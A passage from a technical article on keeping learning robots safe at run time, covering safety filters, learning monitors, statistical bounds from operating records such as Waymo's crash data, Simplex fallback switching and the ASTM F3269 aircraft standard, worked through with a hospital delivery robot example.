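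Fisac and colleagues also derived a stronger version that doesn't require the bound to be correct everywhere. If V is now 0.5 m, it must pass through every value between 0.5 and 0 before the aircraft reaches the floor. If the bound is correct at all states where V is 0.2 m, the safe action can stop V from falling below 0.2 m. The stronger version calculates the probability that there is at least one value of V in that range for which the bound is correct at all states. This probability is a lower limit on the probability of staying safe forever. However, existing numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample states at once, too few for a useful estimate, so the flights used the local check.

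### Three flight experiments

The first experiment tested only the override, with a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s². A quadrotor started in mid-air with every weight in its learned controller set to zero, and immediately fell. Near the floor it reached the edge of the safe set, and the safe controller applied full thrust. The aircraft hovered low while the two controllers took turns. After about 40 s the learned controller made it climb, and by 60 s it was roughly following its target, which alternated between 0.1 m and 1.5 m. The aircraft never crashed, but the overrides slowed its learning, because the algorithm needed data on the results of its own commands.

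In the second experiment, the aircraft also revised its model. After 10 s of data, the Gaussian process produced a disturbance bound that was too narrow, which made the safe set too permissive. The aircraft soon measured disturbances near the edge of the bound. Confidence fell, so the safe controller repeatedly kept the aircraft away from the floor. A new model based on the first 20 s of data gave a smaller safe set, though still larger than the original. The aircraft then resumed flying low, and low confidence caused no further overrides.

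The third experiment introduced a disturbance that the model did not include. A lighter quadrotor flew with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², and at about 45 s the researchers switched on a fan whose airflow was stronger near the floor. Without the confidence check, the aircraft hit the ground several times. With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight. The paper shows one flight of each kind, which demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure its reliability.

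The conditions were also favourable. The analysis covered two state variables, while a separate controller kept the aircraft level. A motion-capture system measured the aircraft's position, so it did not have to estimate its state from camera images.

The fan's effect also increased gradually as the aircraft descended, which gave the aircraft time to respond. A wet patch with a sharp edge might give the delivery robot no such warning. If the robot starts braking 0.40 m from the door and only then measures a deceleration of 0.4 m/s², it will hit the door.

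Engineers can instead learn the disturbance before deployment. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) collects data at each state on a chosen grid and uses the resulting model to correct the commands of any learning policy. Engineers therefore control where the data come from, and in simulation the policies learned with almost no safety violations. But a model that stays fixed after deployment cannot adapt to later changes, such as a floor becoming wet.

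### Safety filters for camera images

A safety filter is software that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for failures that are easy to see but hard to describe with equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Their latent safety filter uses a world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier recognises latent states that show a failure. The filter then learns an approximation of V by trying actions in the world model instead of on the real robot.

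The filter can override any policy, as Fisac's can. On a real arm, it prevented spills while a person or a learned policy controlled the movements. In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, it reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy that had learned only by imitation. However, they acknowledge that even with an exact V, any assurance would extend only as far as the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Later work has added counterparts to Fisac's disturbance bound and confidence check.

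Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, consider the worst plausible result of each action. For example, when an arm slides a fried egg onto a plate, oil that the camera cannot see may change the outcome. They use conformal prediction to choose how far the next latent state may differ from the prediction, and exclude states unlike the training data. Otherwise, the method might block a safe action because of a physically impossible outcome. With a real arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

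*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) adjusts its filter in response to prediction errors during the run. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and evaluates the proposed action by the lowest V within that radius. The aim is for 20% of errors to exceed the radius. Each error outside the radius raises the share of past errors it must cover by 4 percentage points, and each error inside lowers that share by 1 point, so the changes cancel when 20% of errors are outside. A fixed maximum radius prevents the filter from considering states too far from the prediction.

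Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. An earlier filter checked for disagreement among several prediction networks, but the networks all made the same wrong prediction and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the growing prediction error and steered away in time. They also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

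Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it is weak at the settings they used on the real arm. For a 10 s run, the error could exceed the radius in up to 56% of steps without breaking the limit, and the limit holds with a probability of only 75%.

The safety rule can change too. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets a user specify a forbidden outcome with an image, such as one showing objects in a part of a table that must stay clear. The filter avoids latent states too similar to the image, and conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold from labelled examples. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden outcome, so a new rule needs no retraining.

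On a simulated car, the filter's safe controller avoided the forbidden area from 92% of safe starting points, about the same as a filter trained for one fixed area (91%). On a real arm, the filter recognised a forbidden area between two others, while three fixed filters all missed it. The method assumes the world model's training data included the forbidden outcome. The conformal guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the learned V.

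These filters, like monitors that rely on embeddings, cannot distinguish two situations with the same latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions a filter must block as a result. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculate the share of safe examples that fall in a cell with an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe examples do, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block at least 15% of the safe examples to block every unsafe one. In their navigation task, this overlap was lowest when the filter had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. A separate encoder can recover details that the world model discards, but it cannot recover details that the camera did not record.

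### Monitoring the learning process

Monitors can also check whether learning is going well. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* proposes monitors that assess how well the system has learned its environment, how far its policy is from the best one, and how many more interactions it needs to evaluate a new policy.

The paper's example is an imaginary police department whose software learns where to send a patrol car each hour. With three areas and six hours, there are 18 states. For each state, the monitor estimates the value, meaning the total reward the software can expect from there on, and how uncertain that estimate is. Learning is good enough when, in every state, the estimated bias is below 5% of the value and the standard deviation is below 2%. The verdict is "unverified" until the software has tried every action in every state. It is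 then "violated" until the uncertainty is low enough, and "satisfied" after that. Unlike for the hospital's rule, "violated" here only means that the software hasn't learned well enough yet.

The monitor estimates how far a policy is from the best one by dividing the policy's value by an estimate of the best possible value. For that estimate, the monitor uses separate data to choose the best policy and to evaluate that policy. If it used the same data for both, actions that succeeded by luck would look better than they are, and the estimate would be too high.

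The number of interactions still needed indicates whether learning will finish in time. Suppose the standard deviation is 4% after 1,000 deliveries and the limit is 2%. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes about four times as many deliveries, or 4,000 in total. If the hospital has allowed for only 2,500, it can already expect learning to finish late.

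These monitors need a finite list of states and actions, which a robot that navigates by camera does not have. They also require the robot to try every action in every state, which would include driving at full speed towards a nearby patient. If an override prevents this, the verdict stays "unverified". A robot that learns well may still behave unsafely, because if the reward depends only on delivery times, the best policy may be to speed past people.

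### What to recheck after an update

Robots can now revise their skills and programs from experience, as well as their network weights. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in *Agentic Robotics* and stress that each change needs to be evaluated for both gains and regressions. For the delivery robot, the checks depend on which part has changed.

| What changed | What engineers can keep | What they must recheck |
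|---|---|---|
| Navigation policy | Safe set and override | Proofs about the old weights; error rates of forecasts and failure monitors |
| Perception network | Motion model | Errors in measured distance; every threshold calibrated on the network's output |
| Motion model or its error bound | Policy and perception network | Safe set and safe action |
| Safety rule | Motion model | Monitor, safe set and thresholds |

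The override still works under a new navigation policy only if its inputs remain reliable. If the same update changes the perception network, the robot may miss people it used to detect, and a safe set based on distance will not protect them.

Engineers can reduce the work with a control envelope, which lists the commands allowed in each situation. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes a process in which the closed-loop proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope. After retraining, a tool only has to check the new network's inputs and outputs against the envelope. If the tool finds inputs that make the network leave the envelope, engineers can retrain the network or have a monitor replace those commands. Other monitors still check whether the surroundings match the model. Mitsch also suggests comparing safety margins during operation with those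 during training, because a difference may reveal unfamiliar conditions. The paper reports no experiments, but Prebet and colleagues ran this kind of network check for their highway car.

Mootz and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit the probability that a filter accepts an unsafe action. This statistical guarantee holds only if engineers fix the encoder and the scoring network before they see the calibration data, so an update to either requires a new calibration. For a limit of 1%, each calibration requires at least 99 examples of unsafe actions. The hospital can run old recordings through the new encoder to get these examples, as long as nobody used the recordings to train it.

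A new policy can also cause a distribution shift that invalidates the calibration, even if the filter stays the same. For example, the old policy's unsafe actions might mostly have been late braking, while the new policy takes corners too tightly.

Engineers should also count how often the override acts. If the old policy reached the edge of the safe set once a month and the new one does so ten times a day, an error in the safe set has about 300 times as many chances to cause an accident.

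## What does a robot's operating record show about its future runs?

One simple use of a robot's operating record is to count how often an override acts. The hospital may also want to know the chance that the next delivery will break the speed rule. It can estimate this from the monitor's verdicts on past deliveries, if those deliveries resemble the next one.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

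Suppose each delivery breaks the rule with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n clean deliveries in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a record, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is the value that would have given the record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 3,000 deliveries without a violation, the bound is just under one in a thousand. Supporting the same claim takes about 4,744 deliveries if there is one violation and 6,296 if there are two.

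A robot that averages one violation per 1,000 deliveries still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without one. Even a robot whose true rate is below the bound of one in 1,000 may not be safe enough, because at 500 deliveries a day that bound allows a violation every two days on average. Lindemann and colleagues explain that statistical verification covers only a chosen fraction of a system's behaviours.

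### What the engineers believed beforehand

The 95% describes how the method performs over many possible records. To state a probability for this robot's failure rate, engineers need a prior, a description of what they believed before seeing the record. Suppose they expected a failure rate r and trust that figure as much as they would trust a record of w runs. After n runs with k failures, the Bayesian estimate is

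(w·r + k) / (w + n)

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula for events over time, and the formula has the same form for runs. The table compares three engineers who each give their prior the weight of 100 runs.

| Rate expected beforehand | Estimate after 3,000 runs, no failures | Estimate after 3,000 runs, 30 failures |
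|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.32% | 1.29% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.032% | 1.00% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0032% | 0.97% |

The three engineers' estimates nearly agree when the record contains 30 failures, but still differ by a factor of 100 when it contains none. Their priors differed by the same factor, and a record without failures lowers all three estimates by the same proportion.

This is a serious problem for the worst failures. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers modify a robot after each major failure, so the record of the current version normally contains no such failures. Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. Engineers state only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the method finds the most pessimistic estimate that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

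Suppose the hospital's engineers are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and claim nothing else about it. Before the first delivery, the remaining 10% could all be assigned to a robot that always fails, so the worst estimate is about 10%. A clean record of 3,000 deliveries rules out that robot. The worst case now assigns the 10% to a failure rate of about 4.5 in 10,000, which is high enough to raise the estimate but low enough to produce a clean record fairly often. The resulting estimate is 1.1 in 10,000. If the engineers are only 50% sure, it is 1.9 in 10,000.

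Zhao and colleagues extended the method to events in continuous time, to any number of such statements, and to lower as well as upper bounds. They proved that the interval contains the estimate from every prior that fits the statements. They also say that the true rate lies within the interval, but their theorem does not show this. If the true rate were 5 in 10,000, the robot would still have a 22% chance of 3,000 clean deliveries, and both estimates above would then be too low.

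### Checking the record again and again

The 3/n bound assumes that the hospital fixed the number of deliveries in advance. In practice, a manager may check the record, find a violation, and decide to wait for more data. Suppose the hospital accepts the robot as soon as it meets any one of these standards:

- no violations in 3,000 deliveries
- at most one in 4,744
- at most two in 6,296
- at most three in 7,754

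A robot that fails at a rate of exactly one in 1,000 deliveries has a 5% chance of meeting each standard, but with four attempts it has about an 11% chance of meeting at least one. With unlimited attempts at ever longer records, it would eventually pass.

One correction is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With four checks at 1.25% each, the first requires about 4,400 clean deliveries instead of 3,000. Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every delivery. For example, the hospital could compare an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000 with a good rate of 1 in 10,000:

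1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After a clean delivery, multiply the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, because the good robot is slightly more likely to produce one.
3. After a violation, multiply it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.
4. Accept the robot if the score reaches 20.

A robot whose failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, no matter how often the hospital checks it. A robot with no violations reaches it after 3,327 deliveries, 11% more than the fixed test requires. Each violation raises the number of deliveries needed by about 2,557.

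Developers of driverless cars make similar decisions less formally. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they commonly start a new type of vehicle on a small scale and expand if no surprises occur. Without a rule fixed in advance, nobody can calculate how often this process would approve an unsafe vehicle.

### The record of driverless cars

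Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale.

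Google's project became Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it is enough to judge the death rate only if there were no deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes under "serious injury or worse" and does not list them separately, because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the fleet's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, driving the 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

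The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports a 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or worse, and the published figures imply about 3 such crashes against an expected 58. The cars' performance looks similar in earlier data, for which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles.

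Waymo updates these figures about every quarter. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% after 170 million miles and 94% after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The current page's 95% confidence intervals do not account for repeated analysis of the accumulating data. Correcting for this would widen the intervals, but the difference between 3 and 58 is too large for that to change the conclusion.

Three crashes can still be too few to compare rates that are closer together. If the count varies only by chance, a count of three gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes a dispute over a report that put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. A single incident made up a third of the statistical evidence.

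Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes when they examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

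Uncertain mileage makes the crash rate uncertain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that Waymo drove 100 to 130 million miles in four cities over one period. The same reported crashes amount to 6.3 per million miles at the low end of that range and 4.8 at the high end.

### Putting the record into a model

Run-time quantitative verification uses more of the operating record than a single failure rate, which does not show how a violation comes about or what would happen on a longer route. Engineers build a probabilistic model of the robot's behaviour, estimate the model's transition probabilities from the record, and calculate the probability that the required property holds. They repeat the calculation as new data arrive.

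*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a nuclear inspection robot whose main modes are patrol, caution and emergency retrieval. A similar model of the delivery robot could have the states normal, caution and emergency stop. The hospital requires that at most 5% of deliveries end in an emergency stop. Each delivery covers ten corridor sections and starts in the normal state, and the robot may change state after each section.

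The record shows the following:

- In the normal state, the robot switched to caution after 80 of 1,000 sections.
- In the caution state, it stopped after 4 of 100 sections, stayed in caution after 20, and returned to normal after 76.

The probability of being in the caution state is 0 at the start, 8% after one section and about 9% after each later one. From the second section on, each section therefore adds about 0.09 × 0.04, or 0.36%, to the probability of an emergency stop. The exact total for ten sections is 3.2%, which meets the requirement.

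But the 4% is based on only four stops. The 95% interval for that probability runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, and the model has to use the whole interval. In the table, the other two observed frequencies stay fixed at 8% for switching to caution and 20% for staying in caution.

| Stops in the caution state | Interval for the stop probability | Deliveries that end in a stop | Requirement of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
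| 4 of 100 | 1.1% to 9.9% | 0.9% to 7.8% | undecided |
| 40 of 1,000 | 2.9% to 5.4% | 2.3% to 4.3% | satisfied |
| 100 of 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 6.5% to 9.4% | violated |

The three possible verdicts are the same as those a monitor gives for a single run, but here they concern a probability over many runs. They also depend on the model's structure. If an emergency stop becomes more likely the longer the robot stays in caution, a model with only one caution state gives the wrong answer even with perfect estimates.

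Zhao and colleagues used intervals in this way for a simulated underwater robot that inspects six chains anchoring floating wind turbines. The robot can clean a chain with a water jet, but an attempt may fail or, very rarely, cause catastrophic damage. They used the weighted formula above with a range of priors for failed attempts, which happen regularly, and partial priors for damage and successful cleaning.

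Before each attempt, the robot considered different plans for which of the remaining chains to clean. A plan was acceptable if its probability of mission failure was at most 5% and its expected energy use was within what was left in the battery. Among the acceptable plans, the robot chose one that cleaned the most chains. At the third chain, all eight plans were acceptable before the first attempt. That attempt failed, which used energy and raised the estimated rate of failed attempts, leaving seven acceptable plans. A second failure left five, and the third attempt succeeded.

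This one mission shows how the method works, but not how often its estimates are right. The calculated risk of damage also depends heavily on the prior, because the record contained no damage. Zhao and colleagues' prior gave a probability of about 88% that the damage rate was no higher than one or two in 100 million per unit of time. If that prior is too optimistic, the robot could keep accepting plans that exceed the 5% limit.

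### Scoring recorded runs against written rules

Engineers can also use recorded runs to decide what to retrain. *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for robots whose internal workings a regulator cannot inspect. The regulator writes safety rules in signal temporal logic and calculates each recorded run's robustness margin for each rule. The designers then use these margins to change the robot's training, and the regulator tests the new version on new runs.

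Sanano and colleagues tried this on a driver in the video game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3 robot. They recorded 100 runs before and after retraining. For the driver, the designers increased the penalties for speeding and leaving the track, and put less weight on lap time. For the robot, they penalised jerky turns and getting close to obstacles.

| Rule | Runs that passed, before → after | Worst margin, before → after |
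|---|---|---|
| Driver: speed limit | 30 → 83 | −12 → −10 |
| Driver: return to the track in time | 8 → 99 | −19 → −19 |
| Driver: finish the lap in time | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9 → 36 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18 → 54 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
| Robot: do not linger near obstacles | 45 → 67 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

Retraining clearly made violations less common, but for three of the six rules the worst violation was as bad as before. Sanano and colleagues also add up the margins of all 100 runs, and this total can hide violations. Before retraining, the total for the rule about lingering was positive, although 55 runs broke it.

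One hundred runs are also too few to show that failures are rare. The retrained driver finished every lap in time, but its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. It failed to return to the track once, so its failure rate on that task could be as high as 4.7%. Both bounds apply only to the one track on which the driver was trained and tested. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit rules about events that rarely or never occur in the recorded runs.

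### When the record misleads

All these calculations treat past runs as a fair sample of future ones. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list comment by the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The argument also holds only if the runs are independent and every failure is counted.

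The 3/n bound assumes that runs are independent. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 deliveries a day, and on one day in 50 a newly waxed floor causes half of them to break the rule. The overall failure rate is 1%, but a 30-day month has a 55% chance of containing no such day. The record would then show 3,000 clean deliveries and give a bound of 0.1%. For risks that affect a whole day, the sample size is 30 days, not 3,000 deliveries, so the bound is about 10% of days.

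**Unchanged surroundings.** Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its cities has much snow. It adjusts for where the cars drive within each city, but cannot adjust for the time of day. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, so a change in the kind of driving could change the overall figure. The share of trips without passengers also matters, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the fleet's miles in California are now driven without a passenger.

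If the hospital's 3,000 clean deliveries come from three successive policies with 1,000 each, the current policy's own record supports a bound no tighter than 0.3%. Waymo combines data from all its software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. The combined figure describes the fleet's past performance well, but it could hide a recent version that performs worse. Waymo evaluates each new release separately before using it.

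**A monitor that rarely misses violations.** If the monitor misses a fraction m of violations, it records them at a rate of p(1 − m), where p is the true rate. The bound after n runs without a recorded violation therefore becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − m))

For 3,000 deliveries, a miss rate of 20% raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.125%, and a miss rate of 90% raises it to 1%. The same correction applies to counts. If the monitor misses a quarter of all violations and recorded 12, the best estimate of the true number is 12/0.75 = 16.

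Waymo applies this correction to the crash rate of human drivers because police records omit an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives the benchmark of 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%.

The hospital can estimate its monitor's miss rate by staging violations and counting how many the monitor detects, provided the staged violations resemble the real ones. If staff in dark uniforms play the patients, the monitor may detect every staged violation but miss every real one that involves a pale gown against a pale wall. For those violations m would then be 1, and no number of clean deliveries could bound how often they occur.

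## What should happen after an alarm?

The hospital can count violations to learn how often its robot breaks the rule, but an alarm can prevent a violation only if it triggers a response in time. The robot might brake, change its next movement or call for help. Each response has drawbacks and changes what the hospital can later learn from the robot's record.

### A trusted fallback

The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, such as the delivery robot's navigation policy, normally drives, and a decision module switches between it and a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, and Lui Sha later described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The quadrotor that learned to fly above a hard floor had an override of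 this kind.

Engineers do not have to verify the advanced controller, but they do have to choose the right moment to switch. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, call a state recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The decision module must switch if the advanced controller's next command could do either of the following:

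- reach an unsafe state before the next decision
- leave the system in an unrecoverable state at the time of that decision

If the system starts in a recoverable state and always switches under these conditions, it stays safe, because each decision leaves it in a state where the fallback can still take over at the next decision.

### The switching distance

Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards a parked trolley, and its fallback is to brake in a straight line. Let D be the distance to the trolley, v the speed, A the highest acceleration and b the braking rate. Let τ be the longest time until the brakes could act if the decision module doesn't switch now. During that time the policy could accelerate to v + Aτ, and the brakes must then stop the robot from that speed. The policy may therefore keep control only if

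D ≥ vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)² / 2b

This is the condition for the car at the stop sign, written in a different form.

The robot's top speed is 0.8 m/s, and it brakes at 1 m/s². The decision module checks every 0.1 s, and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, so the total delay τ is 0.3 s. At top speed the robot cannot accelerate further, so it travels 0.24 m during the delay and another 0.32 m while braking, or 0.56 m in total.

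If the trolley is 0.60 m away at one check, the policy keeps control. At the next check the distance is 0.52 m, and the decision module switches. The brakes act at 0.36 m, and the robot stops 0.04 m from the trolley. If the module waited until the trolley was only the braking distance of 0.32 m away, the robot would hit it at about 0.57 m/s.

A slower robot needs almost as much room to stop if it can accelerate before the brakes act. At 0.5 m/s with A = 1 m/s², it could reach 0.8 m/s in that time, so it needs about 0.52 m. On the wet floor, where braking is only 0.4 m/s², a robot at top speed needs 1.04 m.

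In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) show how much such a calculation depends on its model. Their parcel-delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The decision module looked one control step (0.05 s) ahead. They deliberately reversed the advanced controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path.

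They then added wheel slip and sensor noise, and limited position updates to one per second. The table gives the largest deviations across six settings, with ten runs each.

| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1.84 to 3.28 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.02 to 1.22 m |
| 10 | 0.50 s | 0.67 to 0.81 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.40 to 0.47 m |

The proof was correct for its equations, but in the more realistic simulation the robot needed to look ahead ten steps instead of one. Jäger and colleagues chose that number by experiment, so the formal guarantee does not cover it. They also report that the arrangement kept a physical robot safe under a controller trained to imitate demonstrations.

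### Handing control back

Once the fallback has slowed the delivery robot a little, the policy may meet the switching condition again. If the decision module returns control immediately, the policy accelerates, the fallback brakes, and the robot lurches along the corridor. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such chattering can wear out motors and make passengers uncomfortable. It can also be dangerous, because switching too often between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025).

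One remedy is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time. Another is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Damare and colleagues return control only if the safety margin would last for several more steps at its present rate of change. If the delivery robot's margin is changing by 0.5 m/s and the hospital wants ten steps of 0.1 s, the margin must be at least 0.5 m before control returns. This condition is a heuristic, but choosing it poorly does not make the system unsafe, because the original condition for switching to the fallback still applies.

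Jäger and colleagues tried three thresholds for returning control and found that a stricter threshold had no consistent effect on how far their robot strayed.

The policy must also be able to continue from wherever the fallback leaves the robot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their Turtlebot's obstacle-avoidance controller could leave the robot in states from which the neural network could not recover. The delivery robot might stop safely at an angle it never encountered in training, and the policy might then give it a poor command as soon as it resumes control.

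### Smaller interventions

A full switch discards everything the policy wants to do, even if only one command is unsafe. Shields and safety filters interfere less.

A shield blocks individual actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds. One removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, and the other replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. Engineers can calculate a shield by treating the robot and its surroundings as opponents in a game, then allowing every action that leaves the robot able to avoid violations forever. If the surroundings behave randomly, a probabilistic shield blocks actions that leave the robot too small a chance of staying safe. These shields need a finite model of the surroundings, and the calculation may be too large for a busy ward.

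The camera-based safety filters described earlier replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Other filters make the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. If the policy proposes a command u₀, such a filter solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all commands u that keep the robot in its safe set

Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, 0.4 m from the trolley, and the policy commands 0.8 m/s. For simplicity, assume the speed changes at once and then stays constant until the brakes act. The highest safe speed is then 0.64 m/s.

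| Method | Response to a request for 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|
| Simplex | The fallback brakes to a stop |
| Shield with speeds of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 m/s | Blocks 0.8 m/s and allows the others |
| Safety filter | Changes the command to 0.64 m/s |

The filter is the least disruptive option, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every step. Jäger and colleagues warn that for some systems the solver may not finish in time or may find no permitted command. They also list chattering as a weakness of filters, whereas Hobbs and colleagues say filters eliminate it. This disagreement probably comes from noise. A filter responds smoothly to smooth inputs, but near the edge of the safe set a fluctuating distance estimate can turn the correction on and off.

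Calling a human helps when the robot needs someone's judgement, for instance to decide whether a dropped vial is contaminated, but it is rarely fast enough to prevent a collision. If a remote operator takes 10 s to respond, the delivery robot travels 8 m at top speed, so it must first slow down or stop by itself.

Humans sometimes need a fallback themselves. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 s, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

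The designers of that system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots could turn the system off. One pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to do so, leaving them with no protection.

### A standard for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the Simplex idea into requirements for unmanned aircraft. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it published the first version in 2017. The standard surrounds an unverified "complex function", such as a neural network, with four trusted parts:

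- an input manager that checks incoming data
- a safety monitor
- one or more recovery functions
- a switch that selects exactly one source of commands

The standard separates the limits that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which recovery begins. Engineers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They should also set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching. They should not use the arrangement to excuse a badly designed complex function.

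Its most useful idea for other robots is coverage. The aircraft may operate only where some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some recovery function can deal with it:

coverage = (conditions covered by monitors) ∩ (conditions covered by recovery functions)

If the hospital has tested its monitor only in good light and its brakes only on dry floors, those tests support using the two together only in well-lit, dry corridors. They don't cover a bright but wet corridor, however well the monitor works there.

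Recovery functions may use only trusted data. This would rule out a fallback for the delivery robot that relied on the policy's perception network without an independent check. However, Schirmer and colleagues point out that the standard specifies what a monitor must achieve but not how engineers should implement it.

### The taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration based on the first version of F3269. A neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centre line, and a controller steered by that estimate. The demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Assured Autonomy, the research programme that partly funded it.

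Three monitors estimated the same position by other means. One used satellite positioning, one used conventional image processing to find the line, and one added up acceleration measurements. Software selected the most trustworthy estimate and issued a normal, slow or halt command. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, which helped the system decide when to resume after slowing or halting.

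The engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In Cofer's examples, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides give no failure rates, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

The system has a "slow" command because a halted aircraft can obstruct a runway. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft often does not need to halt.

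### When stopping is unsafe

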